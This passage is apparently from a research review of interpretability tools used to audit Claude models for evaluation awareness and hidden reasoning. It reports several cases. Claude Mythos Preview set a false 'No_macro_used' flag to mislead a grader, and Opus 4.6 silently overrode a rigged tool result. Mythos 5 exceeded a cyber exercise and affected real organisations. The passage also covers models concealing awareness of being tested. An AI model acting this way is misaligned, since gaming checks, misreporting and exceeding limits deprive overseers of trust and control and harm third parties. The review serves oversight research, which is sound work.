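The mouse result may simply reflect that a vector made from text about mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of one token in the system prompt and steered with the average difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with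 a random vector, and it never gave a non-numeric answer. Neither word in the edit names an odd number, so the steering seems to have changed something that Opus used to choose its answer.

However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives an even number, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that the description was accurate. The vector comes from two texts and the reconstructor. If the reconstructor has learned how "reward" and "penalty" differ in the activations, the vector might work even if the verbalizer had mentioned the reward by luck. A random vector is a weak control. A better one would make the same edit in a sentence written by a person, or in the description of an unrelated activation. If those vectors steered Opus equally well, we would learn that the reconstructor is a good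 steering tool, but little about the verbalizer.

### Agreement with sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can check an explanation without labels by reading the same activation with a second method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between their NLAs' descriptions and the SAE features active at the same point. They note that agreement is hard to measure because NLA claims tend to be more specific than SAE features.

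Because of that difference, agreement with SAE features is reasonable evidence that a description has the right theme, but almost no evidence that its details are correct. A feature for Korean history would support a description equally well whether it named the right chronicle or the wrong one. The team judged the descriptions to be well supported by SAE features overall, even though many of their specific claims were false.

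### Better reconstruction and worse auditing scores

If reconstruction were a good guide to usefulness, an NLA should get better at auditing tasks as its reconstructions improve. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B (four versions of the method, three runs each). Every score rose sharply over the first 100 of 500 steps, but then they diverged:

- **Still improving for most of training.** Naming a secret word, and mentioning a concept that the researchers had injected.
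- **Falling.** Mentioning a plausible technique for solving a mathematics problem, and revealing the historical period of a text.
- **Flat.** Revealing a blogger's age, and telling whether a hint had changed the model's answer.

Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may not contain a blogger's age or a hint's influence, and that the historical period and the mathematical technique may improve reconstruction too little to stay in the description. An auditor who always chose the NLA with the highest FVE could end up with a worse tool for some questions.

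The choice of layer also affects what an explanation reveals. On six of the secret-word models, the standard NLA found the word more reliably when given an activation from an early layer, even though it had been trained only on layer 24. It also described a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once, but still reconstructed only layer 24, did better than the standard NLA on both tests and roughly matched or beat it on the others. So something missing from one layer's description may still appear in another's.

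Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors can instead average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Whether this works depends on how long the information lasts. Descriptions named the secret word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging over more tokens diluted that information. In another test, Qwen had to look up a record with a broken tool and invented the result. Signs that the model represented the result as invented were about equally common throughout the invented passage. Averaging made these signs easier to find until the window grew longer than the passage, and harder after that.

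Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims directly. For 50 extra steps at the end of training, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with several continuations that Qwen might write, rewarding specific, correct claims and penalising false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and the only meaningful loss was in sensitivity to injected concepts.

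An NLA trained with a similar penalty throughout avoided errors by giving vaguer explanations. One source text announced a Korean Language Program event with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. This description is correct, but it doesn't name an institution or specify whether the event is about language or culture.

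Even the brief version of this training doesn't directly reward accuracy about the model's thoughts, because the judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The training might indirectly make those claims more accurate. But because it rewards only checkable claims, it also makes their accuracy a poorer guide to the accuracy of claims the judge can't check.

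### Wording and confidence in activation oracles

Oracles have no reconstructor, so most of these tests don't apply to them. An investigator can instead ask the same question in different ways. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording moved scores by about 10% in either direction. For a model that had deliberately given a poor answer, one version was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second practically supplies the answer. An oracle that changes its answer under rewording is unreliable on that item, but a stable answer could still be a guess that every version of the question suggests.

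*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, first posted in May 2026, tested whether an oracle's confidence can show when to trust it. Torrielli and two colleagues asked four oracles to name the secret words hidden by 20 versions of each target model. They used 100 prompts and three questions per word, which gives 6,000 samples per oracle. They had the correct answers, so they could measure calibration error:

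calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The groups are ten equal ranges of confidence. If an oracle is always 80% confident and is right 60% of the time, its error is 0.20. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four oracles. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
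|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence numbers the oracles wrote were useless for judging whether they were right. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's wrote higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. But the probabilities the oracles gave to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", contained some information about whether they were right. The oracles therefore had some information about their own reliability that their written numbers didn't reflect, much as a target model can have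 information that its self-report omits.

Scoring the candidates worked best because most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password". Even when none of the 20 sampled answers contained the right word, scoring the candidates found it about a quarter of the time. So a wrong answer in free text doesn't show that the activation, or even the oracle, lacks the information. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates and would have to rely on agreement or token probabilities.

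A researcher can calculate agreement without labels, but needs some labels to check whether 80% agreement means 80% accuracy. Labels for five secret words were enough to tune the sampling for the other 15. It is less clear whether the same tuning would work for other content, such as suspicions of being tested.

### Checks that could support a comparison across methods

A comparison of methods needs checks that don't depend on one method's design. Several of these can be adapted to self-reports and probes:

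| Check | Decoder | Self-report | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation | Yes, if a reconstructor exists for the model | Possible, but a short answer would rebuild little | No, a single score contains too little |
| Checking claims about the input | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a property of the input |
| Repeating the reading | At nearby tokens or by resampling | By resampling the answer | At nearby tokens |
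| Changing the wording | Oracles only | Yes | No question to reword, but researchers can refit it on other examples |
| Comparing confidence with accuracy | Yes, with some labels | Yes, with some labels | Yes, with some labels |
| Injecting a known concept | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Probes can also check a decoder's claims. Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, to keep chosen words easy to read from its activations. A new probe then ranked an NLA's true claims about those words above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on a model without this training. Dingeto also replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, while the AUROC on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. This method works only for words chosen in advance, and it requires changing the target model.

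Injecting a concept is the most promising shared check, because the researchers know what they added and it can't be inferred from the text. Lindsey used it on self-reports. Bazzani and Mossing used it on NLAs, adding vectors for 57 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations while the model processed ordinary web pages, then looking for the concepts in the NLA's descriptions. They dropped a 58th concept, xylophones, because its vector didn't make Qwen write about xylophones.

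Researchers could test all the methods on the same injections and include runs with no injection to count false alarms. They would have to fit the probes on different texts from those used to make the vectors, or the probes would be almost guaranteed to detect the vectors. They should also vary the injection strength. In Bazzani and Mossing's main test, each vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer, and a passing suspicion may change the activation much less.

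## What the methods showed in audits of Claude models

When Anthropic audits a new Claude model, it has no planted secret to look for and no labels for what the model recognised or intended. The fullest comparison of methods under these conditions comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and it mostly concerns evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model calls the decoder an "activation oracle", but the decoder wrote a 256-token free-form description of each activation instead of answering questions. It appears to be an early form of the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented three months later.

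### Awareness that Opus 4.6 wrote down and awareness that the NLA found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two measures of test awareness on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They counted a transcript as showing written awareness if a grader found a statement in it that the situation was a test. They counted it as showing awareness by the NLA if any of 50 NLA descriptions, taken at random tokens outside tool calls, indicated a test.

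NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Written awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. Anthropic gives some of the individual figures in its summary of the research:

| Transcripts | NLA-measured awareness | Written awareness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding problems) | 26% | 5% or less |
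| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% | 0% |
| Blackmail test | Lower than written | Above 5% |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Code | 4% | not given |
| Users' conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% | not given |

The 5% threshold comes from the Claude Code row, where the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions reflected the topic rather than a belief about being tested. With only 50 transcripts, the underlying rate could be as high as about 14%. An evaluation score of 6% or 7% is therefore hard to distinguish from the Claude Code rate, while 16% and 26% are harder to attribute to noise.

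Another weakness of the SWE-bench figure is that the grader counted descriptions that only named the benchmark. A model could recognise a familiar task format without representing anything about being watched or scored.

In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across the whole test, though, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA descriptions showed this suspicion.

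Sampling explains part of this. Suppose the model makes a 20-token remark about being tested in a response of 3,000 tokens. The chance that 50 random tokens include at least one from the remark is

1 − (1 − 20/3000)⁵⁰ ≈ 28%

Sampling more tokens would not have solved the problem, because the NLA's descriptions right beside such remarks showed no awareness either. On a single test, the NLA detected suspicion in a transcript where the model had written none and missed suspicion that the model had written out, so a count based on either method alone would be too low.

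### Three attempts to validate the readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the readings by making three changes that should raise or lower the model's belief that it was being tested, then seeing whether the readings moved in the same direction.

The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. As expected, the model's awareness of being tested was rarer in real use, even in conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Those conversations are the most useful control because they look much like alignment tests.

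Next they steered the model by adding their evaluation-awareness vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical size of a middle-layer activation. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the awareness measured by the NLA, and steering away lowered it. This held on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions on which the model wrote nothing about a test.

The upward result is close to an injection test, because the researchers added a "this is a test" vector to the activations and the concept appeared in the NLA's output. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept when it is present. The downward result is more interesting because steering removed readings that had arisen without any intervention. In three alignment evaluations from the original audit, steering away from testing also steadily reduced what the model wrote about being tested, so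 the direction affects the model's own statements as well as the NLA's output.

The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. One GPQA problem began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and listed four lettered options. In the new version, someone who had just run the measurement in a lab casually asked which of four compounds they had made. NLA-measured awareness of being tested was the same or lower on all eleven, though several differences were within noise. The rewriting also removed the exam format, so some of the drop could have come from the grader mistaking references to the format for references to a test.

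All three results are in the expected direction, which is decent evidence that the readings are related to whatever makes the model treat a prompt as a test. The results don't show how large the effect is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

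### Asking the model whether it was in a test

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days and compared it with two older models. In the simulations, the model is a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach applied to earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. It examines both a model's tendency to distinguish tests from deployment and its ability to do so.

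The institute found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, but warned that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. These are its figures on recognition, which Anthropic published in the system card:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a single interaction as an evaluation, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
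| Picked out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, unprompted mentions fell by almost four-fifths while recognition on request more than tripled.

The last row suggests that the tripling exaggerates the change in ability. A model asked about one interaction can score higher by answering "evaluation" more often, and the published figures don't include how often each model wrongly gave that answer for real conversations. Doing so doesn't help when the model has to choose between two conversations, one of which is real. On this task, where guessing gives 50%, Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by only 8 points. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Opus 4.5 on single interactions but clearly worse on pairs.

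The models' written output suggests that Opus 4.6 is less aware of tests than its predecessor, but its answers when asked suggest that it is more aware. The NLA shows signs of awareness on most of Anthropic's evaluations, and the model wrote down almost none of this awareness. The published NLA comparison covers only Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show whether awareness rose or fell between the two models.

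These results can all be true, because mentioning a test, recognising one on request and representing one during the task are different things. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a fall in written awareness could mean either that a model recognises fewer tests or that it has stopped mentioning them. The answers to direct questions favour the second explanation, but not decisively, because a model that rereads a conversation can notice cues it missed the first time. Running the same NLA procedure on both versions would better distinguish the two explanations. The institute and Anthropic used different scenarios, so subtracting one measure from another would not give an amount of hidden awareness.

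Even written evaluation awareness depends heavily on the scenario. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had access to two other early versions of Opus 4.6 and saw so much of it that it declined to give a formal assessment. Written awareness also seems to have varied between tests of a later model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, says Anthropic found more written awareness in Opus 4.8 than in recent models such as Opus 4.7, while results from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite.

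Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use but "not consistently forthright" about it. The claim about forthrightness goes a little beyond the evidence, because a model can stay silent without concealing anything. A model answering a chemistry question, for example, has no particular reason to mention that the question comes from a benchmark.

### Checking one event with two methods

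Rates over many transcripts don't show whether two methods would agree about a single event. Researchers could check this in a few cases in the Opus 4.6 audit.

In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to find the answer by running code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

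Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each of a model's internal features contributed to a particular output. The graph contained features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active, but more strongly to its earlier result. The graph and the NLA therefore indicated the same source for the answer. This is better evidence than two matching readings from the same decoder would be, because the graph estimates causes and doesn't depend on the NLA's text.

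The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect. The graph, as reported, gives no evidence either way on this. These mentions appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That may be right, but it relies on the absence of such mentions at earlier tokens, which is weak evidence. In the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions didn't mention suspicion even right next to places where the model had written it down.

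A second case had confirmation from outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian example, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the right language well before the model used it and almost never named others.

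The researchers suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data. Finding them supports the NLA's account much more strongly than another reading of the activations could, but retraining the model without them would be a stricter test of whether they caused the behaviour.

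The evidence for unspoken reasoning about a grader is more limited. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Nothing it wrote explained why. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

The transcript alone establishes the misconduct here, since the script contains both the macro and the false statement. The NLA adds a motive, though anyone reading the script might guess it, because a variable like that is useful only if something checks for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such reasoning experimentally in Opus 4.6, using the task in which even numbers earned a reward. They were able to steer that model's choice, which shows that a represented reward can affect behaviour, but this can't confirm what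 Mythos Preview represented when it wrote the variable.

### Guessing the causes from the behaviour alone

Anthropic's researchers mostly present the NLA as a source of hypotheses, which they then check by other means. The tool would add little in that role if an investigator could have thought of the same hypotheses without it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published case studies. For each one, they described the behaviour without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best explanations, ten times each. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three:

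| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | Translated prompts paired with untranslated answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring a wrong tool result | The model had already computed the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model had planned the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

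Neither model could have learned the answers from the NLA paper, which came out after their training data ended. But they may have already known the answer for the couplet, because Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published their finding about the "rabbit" rhyme in 2025. The descriptions may also have helped the models, since people who already know a cause may mention the details that matter and leave out the distracting ones, even if they try not to.

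The reply is still convincing for these cases, and the original paper supports it in one of them. Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 although its own calculations gave 24. Before they used the NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer.

However, someone with five plausible explanations for the Russian answers, including the right one, would still have to decide which to pursue. The NLA's early references to Russian were a reason to look for a problem in the training data. Karvonen and colleagues expect a frontier model to need at most 10 to 100 guesses to get roughly the right explanation for almost any odd behaviour. If so, they argue, it is important to get better at choosing between hypotheses. The NLA didn't help in their CHIVE experiments, which tested that skill.

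They also note that auditors begin with evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders already in mind, so a decoder that reports either one is corroborating a suspicion. How strongly it does so depends on how often the decoder would report the same thing when it wasn't true. Donnelly and colleagues tested activation oracles' answers about evaluation awareness against their § marker, but nobody has measured how often an NLA's claims about a model's beliefs are false positives. Karvonen and colleagues do see a use for decoders in scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual descriptions, when there is no particular behaviour to explain yet.

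### Why Anthropic wants these readings

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a substantial shift in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team over the previous year. The team had mainly pursued a complete account of how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

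Reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is the growing number of real incidents to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation drove the decision. CHIVE offers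 a way to test explanations of what drove a decision, but there is no agreed test for claims about what the model was thinking.

Most of the evidence from these audits comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, developed the NLA and chose which cases to publish. Claude rewrote the prompts for the realism test, and a Claude grader judged whether they had become more realistic. Anthropic has published results unfavorable to its method, including the blackmail result, and three of the CHIVE study's four authors also worked on the NLA paper. But outside researchers can't repeat the NLA readings, because Claude's weights are not public. The UK AI Security Institute's figures are the main independent evidence on Opus 4.6, and they are based entirely on the model's writing and its answers to questions.
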